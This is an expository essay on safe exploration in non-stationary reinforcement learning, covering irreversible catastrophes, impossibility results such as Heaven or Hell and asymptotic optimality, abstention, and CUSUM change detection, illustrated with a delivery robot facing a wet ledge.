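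Random parts of the environment also stay surprising no matter how often the agent visits them. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that stays in front of a screen of static because it can't predict the next picture. A wet ledge poses a similar problem because the uncertainty about each step is aleatoric. Steinparz and colleagues train the agent to ignore features unrelated to its own actions, which only partly solves the problem. This probably wouldn't help on the ledge, because the robot's own steps lead to the falls.

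*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a curious agent in a video game that learns to avoid death only because restarting the level is "boring" to it. If a change to the environment introduces a new way to die, that death would be novel the first time, so curiosity wouldn't lead the agent to avoid it.

### Starting again from nothing

If old knowledge misleads the agent, its designers can have it discard everything it has learned and start again. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that does this on a schedule. At each restart, the algorithm sets the value of every action to the theoretical maximum so that the agent will try them all again.

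The robot's rating of every route would go back to 10, including the open stairwell, which it had learned to rate at −100. The spill did not affect the stairwell, but the robot would have to fall down it again to relearn that it is dangerous.

Nonaka and colleagues object to complete restarts because they waste what the agent has learned. Their partial restart raises each value only by the most that the environment could have changed it. If that limit were 20 points, the stairwell's value would rise from −100 to −80 and remain the lowest. This method requires a known limit on the total change, which the robot doesn't have for a spill. In their tests, the new kinds of restart reduced regret by up to 91% compared with the original algorithm. Rewards ran from 0 to 1 and the researchers didn't measure harm, so the improvement is in speed. The partial restart also preserves warnings, but nobody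 tested this side effect.

Gradual forgetting can erase the same warnings more slowly. The method of Störck and colleagues repeatedly picks random states and moves their values a little towards a baseline $b$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\, b$$

They prove that the value of any action the agent no longer tries drifts all the way to $b$, and this includes dangerous actions it has learned to avoid. With $b = 0$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the stairwell's value of −100 shrinks to about −37 after 100 updates and to about −1 after 460. The detour, at 4, would still look better than the stairwell. In cliff walking, though, every step has a reward of −1, so every real route has a value below zero, and stepping off the cliff would eventually look like the best action.

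Störck and colleagues observed the harmless version of this in Mountain Car, where zero is also an optimistic value. As the engine weakened, positions the car had neglected became attractive. The car explored them and still reached the goal in nearly all the sample runs. The valley contained nothing dangerous, and they measured only reward.

Neural networks can forget dangers without any such mechanism. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that DQN kept returning to catastrophic states even in simple, unchanging tasks. Once the agent avoids a danger, examples of it disappear from the replay buffer, and the network gradually loses what it learned from them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent had mastered Pong, but its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still swung between $10^{-9}$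 and 0.3.

Lipton and colleagues keep a permanent store of the states that came shortly before each catastrophe, train a second network to recognise them, and penalize the agent for entering them. Unlike most work on exploration, their study counts catastrophes, and in the simple tasks the agents learned to avoid them indefinitely. Just after the environment changes, however, the store contains only the old dangers. The wet ledge is added only after the agent has fallen, and it stays in the store after someone has mopped it dry. Their guarantee also weakens, because it limits the lost reward only if the best policy rarely enters the penalized states, and after a change the best route may lead through them.

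Gajane, Ortner and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous exploration for navigating in non-stationary CMPs*, calculate how much an agent must explore if it has to relearn its surroundings after every change. Their agent has no rewards and only has to know which states it can reach within about $L$ steps, and how to reach them. Every step at which it lacks this knowledge counts as an exploration step. If the agent faces $F$ different environments in a row, counting the original one, the number of exploration steps is at most of order $F^2$.

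The number of turns is squared because the agent, while it is still learning, can't tell when a change has happened. A room it discovers may have just opened or may always have been there. The agent therefore runs several learners in parallel, started at different times so that one is likely to see only the current environment. After $T$ turns there are about $\sqrt{T}$ learners, and each has had about $\sqrt{T}$ turns. A learner that needs $m$ turns therefore gets them only after the agent has taken about $m^2$.

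The bound describes how the amount of exploration grows rather than giving a practical amount. For a grid of 16 states with four actions, $L = 10$ and routes up to 50% longer than necessary, the main term is about 25 billion steps before squaring and before including its logarithmic factor. Gajane and colleagues also assume that every state has a reset action that always returns the agent to the start, because the agent could otherwise get stuck. This makes every trial reversible, and they count neither harm nor lost reward.

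### The cost of not exploring

None of this makes it safe to stop exploring. A robot with a frozen policy loses 39 points on every trip over the wet ledge. Over 100 trips it loses 3,900 points, equal to the penalties for 39 falls. A few dangerous trials are worthwhile if they would lead it to the detour. *Tracking Drift (2026)* describes the trade-off in terms of time: too little exploration slows recovery after a change, and too much wastes experience while nothing is changing.

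An agent that only exploits may also never detect a change. Once the robot has switched to the detour, it won't learn that someone has mopped the ledge unless it goes back to look. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore force their agent to try a fixed set of actions at regular intervals, and reset its learning algorithm completely when the results shift. This consistently beat earlier methods in their experiments on nine kinds of bandit problem.

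Their measure is regret, and bandit problems contain no fatal actions. With four actions and 5% of steps set aside for forced trials, the agent would try each action once every 80 steps, with the first round in steps one to four. If one action were fatal, the agent would be dead by the fourth step, whereas under epsilon-greedy it would have an 8% chance of reaching step 200.

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad trial can do. Behdin and colleagues argue that agents that still receive a reward signal after deployment should never stop learning. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the policy every couple of hours from users' reactions, and the updated system made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion,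 so this success is poor evidence for constant learning by an agent that could fall off a ledge.

Regret doesn't distinguish one serious accident from many small losses. Suppose one robot falls once, earning −100 on a trip where the detour would have earned 4, and another takes a route one point worse than the detour 104 times. Both have a regret of 104. Most of the studies of exploration after a change report only regret, reward or learning time, so their rankings don't show which method causes the fewest accidents.

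*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) measures harm more directly, by counting collisions and near misses in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. It looks separately at the short periods after the traffic changes, when an agent that recovers too slowly can cause a burst of unsafe behaviour even if its long-run performance barely drops. The paper's method restricts the agent's actions when it forecasts a change larger than any the agent has previously recovered from, and this reduced violations mainly in those periods. The experiment didn't compare exploration rules, so it doesn't show which is safest.

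The argument for exploring also holds only if the agent survives its trials and can use what it learns. The 39 falls are acceptable only if someone repairs the robot each time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent (2020)* presents a fundamental negative result about exploring safely in environments where damage can be permanent.

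## When exploration ends in catastrophe

The robot could survive a few trials on the wet ledge because somebody repaired it after every fall. Without repairs, even a small risk becomes serious. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, and on average, somebody there wrecks the robot once in a hundred trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so a robot that judges each trip on its own will always take the direct route. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total over any run of 23 trips or more. A robot that always goes through the crowd has only a 37% chance of surviving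 100 trips.

Losing the robot is a catastrophe, an error that no later action can repair. The wrecked robot is in a trap state, a bad state it can't leave. Much of the theory of exploration assumes that there are no catastrophes or trap states.

### Environments where every mistake can be undone

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel objected to the assumption that environments are ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that researchers treated the assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a model helicopter that has crashed can't fly back to where it was.

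"Ergodic" has other meanings in the literature. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reserves it for environments where the agent can reach every state whatever policy it follows, and calls Moldovan and Abbeel's property "communicating". Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic if one agent's average over an infinitely long run equals the average over infinitely many agents at a single step. A plainer name for Moldovan and Abbeel's property is "recoverable".

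An environment's diameter measures how long recovery can take. For each pair of states, find the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average. The diameter is the largest of these averages:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'\right]$$

If the agent can't leave some state, the diameter $D$ is infinite. Many upper bounds on regret grow with $D$, so they guarantee nothing in an environment with such a trap. Bartlett and Tewari (2009) explain in *REGAL* that theorists exclude these environments because nobody can guarantee low regret for an agent that may end up unable to reach the best states. The assumption that an environment has no traps is still "fairly standard", according to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025).

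Theories of changing environments often keep this assumption too. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) and *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both assume that the environment is recoverable at every moment, which excludes any change that removes the way back. Moldovan and Abbeel mention skiers, who avoid slopes into valleys with no lift to bring them up again. Suppose the robot goes down to a basement by a ramp too steep to climb, and comes back by lift. If the lift breaks down permanently, the robot can't return from its next trip down, and nothing at the top of the ramp warns it because the ramp hasn't changed.

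The other common approach is to reset the agent after each episode, as on the frozen lake. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that most methods with guarantees therefore assume that fatal mistakes are either impossible or acceptable in large numbers. Neither assumption suits a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless a simulator is accurate enough for the agent to make its fatal mistakes there. But when the environment changes, the simulator may become outdated along with the agent.

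An agent doesn't need full recoverability, though. A robot that breaks a vase can't make it whole again, but it can still make its deliveries. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) instead uses a condition based on value. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future rewards after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch gets later. This condition allows for the broken vase but rules out the basement.

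Moldovan and Abbeel proposed exploring only where the agent can probably get back. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if the agent has at least probability $\delta$ of returning home whenever someone recalls it. They tested this with a simulated rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of real Martian terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. With ordinary exploration, it soon got stuck. Compared with ordinary exploration, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much at $\delta = 0.98$ and about eleven times as much at 0.70. These seem to be single runs, so the ratios are rough, but safe exploration clearly did better because a stuck rover can learn little more about the terrain.

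The probability of return is based on the agent's beliefs, so it can be wrong after the environment changes. A way back is also useful only if the agent can find it. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a state certainly has an exit, but the agent doesn't know which of two actions is the exit. They count entering that state as unsafe.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose builders close both the ledge and the detour and install two identical doors. One leads to the delivery point, and the other opens onto an empty lift shaft. The robot has never used either door and has no way to tell which is which.

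Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent doesn't know which is which, so trying either action could leave it with low reward permanently, but avoiding that action could mean missing the high reward.

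No learning algorithm can solve this problem. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step, Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the first door with probability $q$. The agent ends up in Hell with probability $q$ if Hell is behind the first door, and $1-q$ if it is behind the second. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so the expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two environments. Osband and Van Roy note that this holds even for an agent that knows everything except which door is which.

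Regret is linear when it grows in proportion to $T$, so the average loss per step never shrinks. Theorists usually say an agent has learned its environment only if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average loss per step falls towards zero. In Heaven or Hell, more time doesn't help, because the agent makes the only decision that matters before its first observation.

Comparing the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes makes the problem disappear on paper. An early version of the example appears in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, where the agent stays in heaven as long as it prays and goes to hell if it curses once. In hell, praying earns no more than cursing, so an agent scored on its actual history would have no further regret. Kosoy shows that algorithms that achieve sublinear regret by this measure across sufficiently general environments eventually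 enter every trap they encounter.

Real choices are rarely this symmetrical; a person, for instance, would look through the door before stepping in. But the example proves that an agent needs something besides its own trials. Plaut and colleagues sort the possibilities into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid fatal errors, or it can get outside help. A change in the environment weakens the second possibility, because the agent's prior knowledge describes the old building.

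### Why endless exploration ends in disaster

An agent could pursue a weaker goal than sublinear regret: accept its early losses and try only to act as well as possible in the end. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this goal is dangerous.

Let $V^\pi(h)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ after a history $h$, on a scale where 1 means the highest reward forever, and let $V^*(h)$ be the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

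$$V^*(h) - V^\pi(h) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

as the history gets longer. (A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, which includes environments that change.) For weak asymptotic optimality, only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero.

Both values start from the agent's present history, including any disasters in it. Once the robot is wrecked at the bottom of the lift shaft, every policy, including the best one, earns nothing, so the gap between the two values is zero and the robot counts as optimal.

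The theorem also needs a definition of what can still happen to the agent. An event, such as the agent's destruction, is accessible infinitely often if three things hold:

- A situation that a program could recognize keeps coming up, without end.
- From that situation, some computable plan of a fixed number of steps can cause the event.
- Each time the agent carries out the plan, the event has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of happening.

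For the robot, the situation might be standing at the top of a staircase and the plan might be to drive forward.

The remaining assumption is "No Heaven", which rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1 in the true environment. The agent may receive the highest reward repeatedly, but not nearly all the time. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is no longer accessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's word. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents.

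The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything, over and over. Suppose the robot has driven off the staircase landing 50 times, survived, and decided never to do it again. A second environment could be identical to the true one until the 51st attempt, and then give the robot the highest reward forever. That environment is computable and fits everything the robot has seen. If the robot refused a 51st attempt, it would fall permanently short of the best policy there. But an asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in every computable environment, and the robot can't tell which of the two it is in until it makes the attempt. So it tries again, and the same argument applies to the 52nd attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

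One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out without jumping.

How much this matters for real agents depends on three parts of the argument. The first is the No Heaven assumption, which seems reasonable for most tasks, since a delivery robot could nearly always be doing a little better. It could fail where the maximum reward is easy to get. A heating controller that earned the highest reward whenever the room was at the right temperature would soon have no higher reward to look for. Still, Cohen, Catt and Hutter say the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

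"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If someone puts a gate across the staircase, the robot can no longer drive off the landing, but it is unharmed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every opportunity to destroy itself would mean losing most of its abilities, as it would for a person.

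The aim itself is the most questionable part. Nobody needs a robot that would succeed even in a world where falling down the stairs for the 51st time brings a huge reward. An agent can instead weigh each possibility by its probability and maximize its expected reward, and such an agent may stop exploring. In Cohen, Catt and Hutter's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the change never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start, because one trial raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, no later trial is worthwhile.

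This agent will not explore forever, but if the second action starts to yield reward at step 1,000, the agent will never discover the change. A deployed agent may face this kind of change. Whether the agent was right to stop exploring depends on its prior beliefs, and an agent with overconfident beliefs may stop too early or take a risk it shouldn't.

### How quickly exploration has to fall off

An agent could also explore less and less often. Suppose that at each step $t$, starting from $t = 2$, it faces a risk of $1/t$ of a fatal trial. Its chance of surviving to step $n$ is

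$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$$

which shrinks to zero. If the risk is $1/t^2$ instead, the chance is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\right) = \frac{n+1}{2n}$$

which never drops below one half. After 1,000 steps, the first agent has a 0.1% chance of being intact and the second a 50% chance. In general, as long as no single step is certain to be fatal, the agent has some chance of surviving forever if the risks add up to a finite total, and none if they don't. The sum $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without limit, whereas $1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \dots$ comes to about 0.64.

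An agent that explores with probability $1/t^2$ makes fewer than one trial on average, however long it runs, so it would almost certainly miss a change in its environment that came late. To keep detecting changes through its own trials, an agent must explore forever, and if each trial carries a fixed risk of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed.

No deployment lasts forever, however, so an agent that would eventually meet with catastrophe may still be likely to survive its deployment. Suppose each exploratory trial is fatal with probability 1% and the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. A fatal trial is certain in the long run, but the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 91%, and its chance of surviving a million is about 87%. If it explores at a constant rate of 5% instead, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.7%. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's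 theorem does not distinguish between the two agents because it concerns only the limit. For a deployment of known length, it is more useful to calculate the chance of surviving to the end date by multiplying together the chances of surviving each step. This requires an estimate of the risk per trial, which a change in the environment can make wrong.

### When the agent can decline to act

Neither door in the Heaven or Hell problem is safe, but many real agents also have a fallback action, such as stopping. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent with this option. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned.

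The point $x = 0$ represents a completely familiar situation, and the distance $\lVert x \rVert$ measures how unfamiliar any other situation is. Two assumptions connect familiar situations to unfamiliar ones: committing is worthwhile at 0, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. An agent that knows $L$ can therefore trust its policy close to 0 but not far away.

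Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility theorems. The first concerns agents that begin by trying everything once, as many standard algorithms do. Suppose committing earns $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever it sees, then has a regret of at least

$$0 - (1 - L\lVert x \rVert) = L\lVert x \rVert - 1$$

in that round. If the average distance of situations is infinite, so is the agent's expected regret, after one action. The same proof works, with small changes, for an agent that commits only with some fixed probability or waits a fixed number of rounds first.

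The average distance can be infinite even if half of all situations are within a distance of 2. This happens, for example, when the chance of a distance of at least $R$ is $1/R$ for every $R$ above 1. But the result depends entirely on the extreme cases. If no distance could exceed a million, the average would be about 15, and with $L = 1$ the expected regret of the first round would be about 14. Real losses have some upper limit, so the theorem is best read as a warning that an agent's typical situations may be a very poor guide to its expected loss.

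The second theorem shows that caution also has a limit. Suppose every situation is at distance $T$ from the familiar point, where $T$ is also the number of rounds. Committing might earn 1 everywhere, or it might earn $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$, which is $1 - LT$ at this distance. Both possibilities give a reward of 1 at the familiar point, so the agent can't use its earlier experience to tell which is true. Suppose each is true with probability $1/2$.

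- If the agent ever commits, there is a 50% chance that it loses $LT - 1$ or more, so its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$.
- If it never commits, there is a 50% chance that it misses a reward of 1 in all $T$ rounds, so its expected regret is $T/2$.

The agent learns nothing about the coin's result until it first commits, so the result can't influence whether it makes that first commitment. However the agent mixes the two courses, its expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of the two amounts. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is about 500. Both amounts grow in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

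The agent can still avoid harm in this example by always abstaining, in which case it loses only the rewards it might have earned. So the theorem rules out being both safe and effective. It also relies on an artificial setup in which situations become stranger as the planned run gets longer. If the distribution of situations stays fixed, Liaw and Plaut's abstention algorithm achieves sublinear regret.

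Their model fits a robot on a new floor better than a robot at the spill. The fork in front of the wet ledge looks familiar, so its distance is close to zero, but committing there now loses points. The assumption that the old policy works in familiar situations fails here, and an agent that relied on distance alone would still commit.

### What makes a catastrophe possible, and what makes it likely

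A catastrophe requires only that an irreparable outcome is within reach and that the agent takes an action that can lead to it. The agent may take that action to learn something or because the action is safe according to an outdated model. Other conditions affect how likely the catastrophe is, or whether any agent could have avoided it.

The distance to a trap matters most for an agent that explores at random. With four actions available, it has a 1 in 4 chance of making the one move that leads to a trap beside it, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making five particular moves in a row. Distance protects a planning agent less, because a planner that mistakes a distant trap for a good place will go straight there.

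Harmless warning signs give the agent a chance to learn about a danger before it causes a catastrophe. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a beginner with a model helicopter lifts it slightly off the ground and puts it down again, staying low enough that switching it off is always safe. Similarly, the robot could learn about the spill safely if its wheels slipped a little before it reached the ledge.

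Some dangers give no such sign. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) simulated one in which an agent chose between two options that gave 1 point with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the first option could also lose the agent 1,000 points. Their regret figures imply a 1% chance of this per choice and 100 choices per run. Until the loss happened, the option gave the same rewards as in a safe world, so each time the agent chose it without a loss, the agent became slightly more confident that it was safe.

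In one set of runs, 99% of the worlds were risky. An agent that started with this correct figure had a catastrophe in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for an agent that thought only 1% were risky. The higher rate is about the chance of at least one catastrophe from a hundred independent 1% risks. Exploring by Thompson sampling made almost no difference to the agent with the wrong figure. An agent that formed its beliefs in a safe environment faces much the same problem when the environment becomes risky. Excessive caution, however, also hurt performance. When 99% of the worlds were safe, an agent that planned for the risky ones had no catastrophes, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary agent with correct beliefs, but its median regret was 39.6 instead of 0.4.

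Catastrophe is even more likely when the agent has no fallback action. A delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight can't. But an agent that has a fallback may fail to use it, and one without a fallback may choose correctly by luck. Exploration can end in catastrophe even when the agent has warnings, a fallback, relevant knowledge or outside help. All four must be absent only for the stronger conclusion of Heaven or Hell, that no agent could do better than guess.

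Repetition turns small risks into large ones. An agent that takes a risk of 0.001 a hundred times has about a 10% chance of disaster, and one that takes it 1,000 times has

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

This calculation applies when each trial carries an independent risk, as with slips on a wet floor. It doesn't apply when the uncertainty is epistemic. If there is a one in a thousand chance that a new floor panel can't bear the robot's weight, and it otherwise always can, the first crossing shows which is true, so crossing 1,000 times is no more dangerous than crossing once.

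When many copies of an agent share one model, a single error can destroy all of them. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of wrongly rating a fatal action as safe. If 1,000 robots have separate models with unrelated errors, there is a 63% chance of losing at least one, and the average loss is one robot. If they all share one model, the average loss is the same, but there is a 99.9% chance of losing none and a 0.1% chance of losing them all. Sharing can also save the fleet if the robots don't all act at once, because the first loss can be used to correct the model for the other 999, provided that a person or the model itself detects from the loss that the environment has changed before the others take the same action.

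## How long the agent takes to notice the change and adapt

The loss of one robot can save the rest of a fleet only if the fleet's software detects from a few falls that the ledge has changed. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A monitor reads a stream of observations whose probability distribution changes at an unknown moment. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely raise a false one. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm.

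### Adding up the evidence

The classic method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced for industrial quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, describe how it works. The designer specifies the probability of each observation $x$ before the change, $f_0(x)$, and after it, $f_1(x)$. Each observation then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio:

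$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The score is positive if the observation is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero and can't go below it:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. The scores are negative on average before the change, so the total keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so it climbs. Without the floor at zero, 10,000 steps on the dry ledge would leave the total so far below zero that the robot would need nearly 5,000 wet steps to bring it back to zero.

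The average climb per observation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Suppose the designer wants at least $\gamma$ observations between false alarms on average. Setting $b = \ln \gamma$ guarantees this, and the average delay is then roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to text from a language model, explains the delay in terms of evidence. Each observation adds $D$ units of evidence on average, and the test stops once the total reaches $\ln \gamma$, so the average delay is about $\ln \gamma / D$ observations. This approximation improves as false alarms become rarer. In that limit, no other test has a shorter average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time.

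*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between delay and false alarms with a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The change is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

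### Falls and slips on the ledge

The spill raises the chance of a fall on the ledge from 1% to 10% per step, so a fall scores $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, and a safe step scores about −0.095. After the spill, the average score is 0.144 per step. To limit false alarms to one per 10,000 steps, the robot needs a threshold of 9.21, which gives a delay of about 64 steps. The chance of taking 64 steps on the wet ledge without a fall is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%.

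Even that figure overstates how well the test works. Reaching 9.21 takes at least four falls, so a robot destroyed by its first fall will never trigger the alarm. If it survives all 64 steps without falling, its total is still zero. Only a fleet with a shared monitor, or a robot that somebody repairs after each fall, can detect the spill from falls, and detection would take about six falls on average. That is fewer than the roughly 13 falls the robot needed when it pooled its new data with 10,000 old steps, but CUSUM has the advantage that both rates are specified beforehand.

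Now suppose the robot also monitors its wheels, which slip harmlessly on 10% of dry steps and 50% of wet ones. Each wet step then supplies 0.51 units of evidence on average. The delay falls to about 18 steps, and the chance of surviving them rises to 15%. A sensor that rarely registers a slip on a dry floor would do better still:

| What the robot monitors | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Chance of no fall meanwhile | Delay, one false alarm per 100 steps | Chance of no fall meanwhile |
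|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, rising from 1% to 10% | 64 steps | 0.1% | 32 steps | 3% |
| Slips, rising from 10% to 50% | 18 steps | 15% | 9 steps | 39% |
| Slips, rising from 1% to 50% | 6 steps | 53% | 3 steps | 73% |

CUSUM's delay is already close to the shortest possible, so a more sophisticated test would help little. It would help much more to have a better warning sign, ideally one that appears before the danger does. For example, if the liquid has also run into the corridor, the robot can collect its 18 observations there, where it can't fall off anything.

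The delay is a number of observations, so measuring more often also shortens it in time. Xie and colleagues note that a delay of 60 samples lasts two months for a monitor that samples once a day and one second for one that samples 60 times a second. More frequent measurement helps the robot only if each reading adds new evidence, and repeated readings of the same slip do not.

Accepting more false alarms halves the delay in the table, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Taking the detour over a dry ledge loses only 0.6 points per trip, so a robot that responds this way can tolerate many false alarms. Many false alarms would be unacceptable if the robot instead discarded everything it had learned, because each one would send it back to the open stairwell.

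The designer also has to guess how large the change will be. If a test is tuned to a 10% fall rate, its scores are negative on average whenever the true rate is below about 4%. If the spill had raised the rate to 3%, the total would keep returning to zero, even though the robot would be losing more than 9 points per trip by staying on the ledge. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalized likelihood ratio test that instead estimates the new rate from the data as they arrive. It has approximately the same delay as a test tuned to the true new rate, but it has to store past observations instead of a single total.

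Even then, small changes take a long time to detect. With repairs after each fall, the robot makes about 16 trips during the 64-step delay and loses about 600 points compared with taking the detour. If the fall rate had risen only to 1.5%, the delay would be about 8,400 steps and the loss about 3,500 points. A mild change can therefore do more total damage than a severe one before the alarm goes off, provided that the agent can recover from every accident.

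### Changes the agent never sees

All these delays apply only if the robot keeps using the ledge. On the detour, its observations are the same whether the ledge is wet or dry, so $D$ is zero and the delay is infinite. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) captures this dependence on the agent's behavior by giving each policy $\pi$ an information number $I_\pi$, where a larger number means a shorter delay. A policy with high reward may have a low information number, so an agent may have to give up some reward to detect changes quickly.

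An agent does not notice changes in a place it avoids. This helps if the place has become more dangerous, but it is a problem if a danger has gone or if the agent may later be forced back to a route it last checked months ago.

Forced trials are the usual remedy, but they can be slow to detect a change. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their bandit method, which tries a fixed set of actions at intervals, in runs of 50,000 rounds with about nine changes each. When the method tried the actions in a fixed order, it detected 5.1 of the changes on average, after a mean delay of 1,624 rounds. Giving more of the forced trials to the actions with the strongest evidence of a change raised the number detected to 6.3 and cut the mean delay to 1,030 rounds. These delays cover only the detected changes, so they understate how long an agent may go without noticing a change.

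The improved rule has a safety drawback that these experiments couldn't reveal. After one fall, going to the ledge would be the action with the strongest evidence of a change, so the rule would send the robot there more often.

### A detector that could not fire

An agent could instead watch for a drop in its own results. MASTER, an algorithm that Wei and Luo published in 2021, does this. It runs copies of a learning algorithm over periods of different lengths, and restarts them when rewards differ too much from what the learner should achieve in an unchanging environment. MASTER works with many ordinary learning algorithms and needs no advance information about how often or how much the environment changes. According to its published analysis, its regret grows as slowly as possible.

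Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, showed that the thresholds for "too much" are impractically high. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy can't exceed 1. But over a planned run of $T$ steps, the threshold for the stricter of MASTER's two tests is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

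where $\delta$, which is less than 1, is the permitted probability of error. At $T = 100{,}000$ this is about 35. It drops to 1 only at about 1.24 billion steps, which would take a robot 39 years at one step per second. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a choice between just two options, the minimum is 143 billion steps.

(The 1.24 billion figure is where both tests become able to fire. The looser test has a factor of 18 instead of 54, and the same arithmetic rules it out only below about 80 million steps. That is still far longer than most experiments.)

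Simulations confirmed the problem. Several algorithms each chose among five options for 100,000 steps, in 4,000 runs per setting. MASTER never declared a change, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random on 5% of steps. Algorithms with dedicated change detectors had lower regret. When ten changes shifted average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, one of these algorithms declared an average of 8.3 changes per run.

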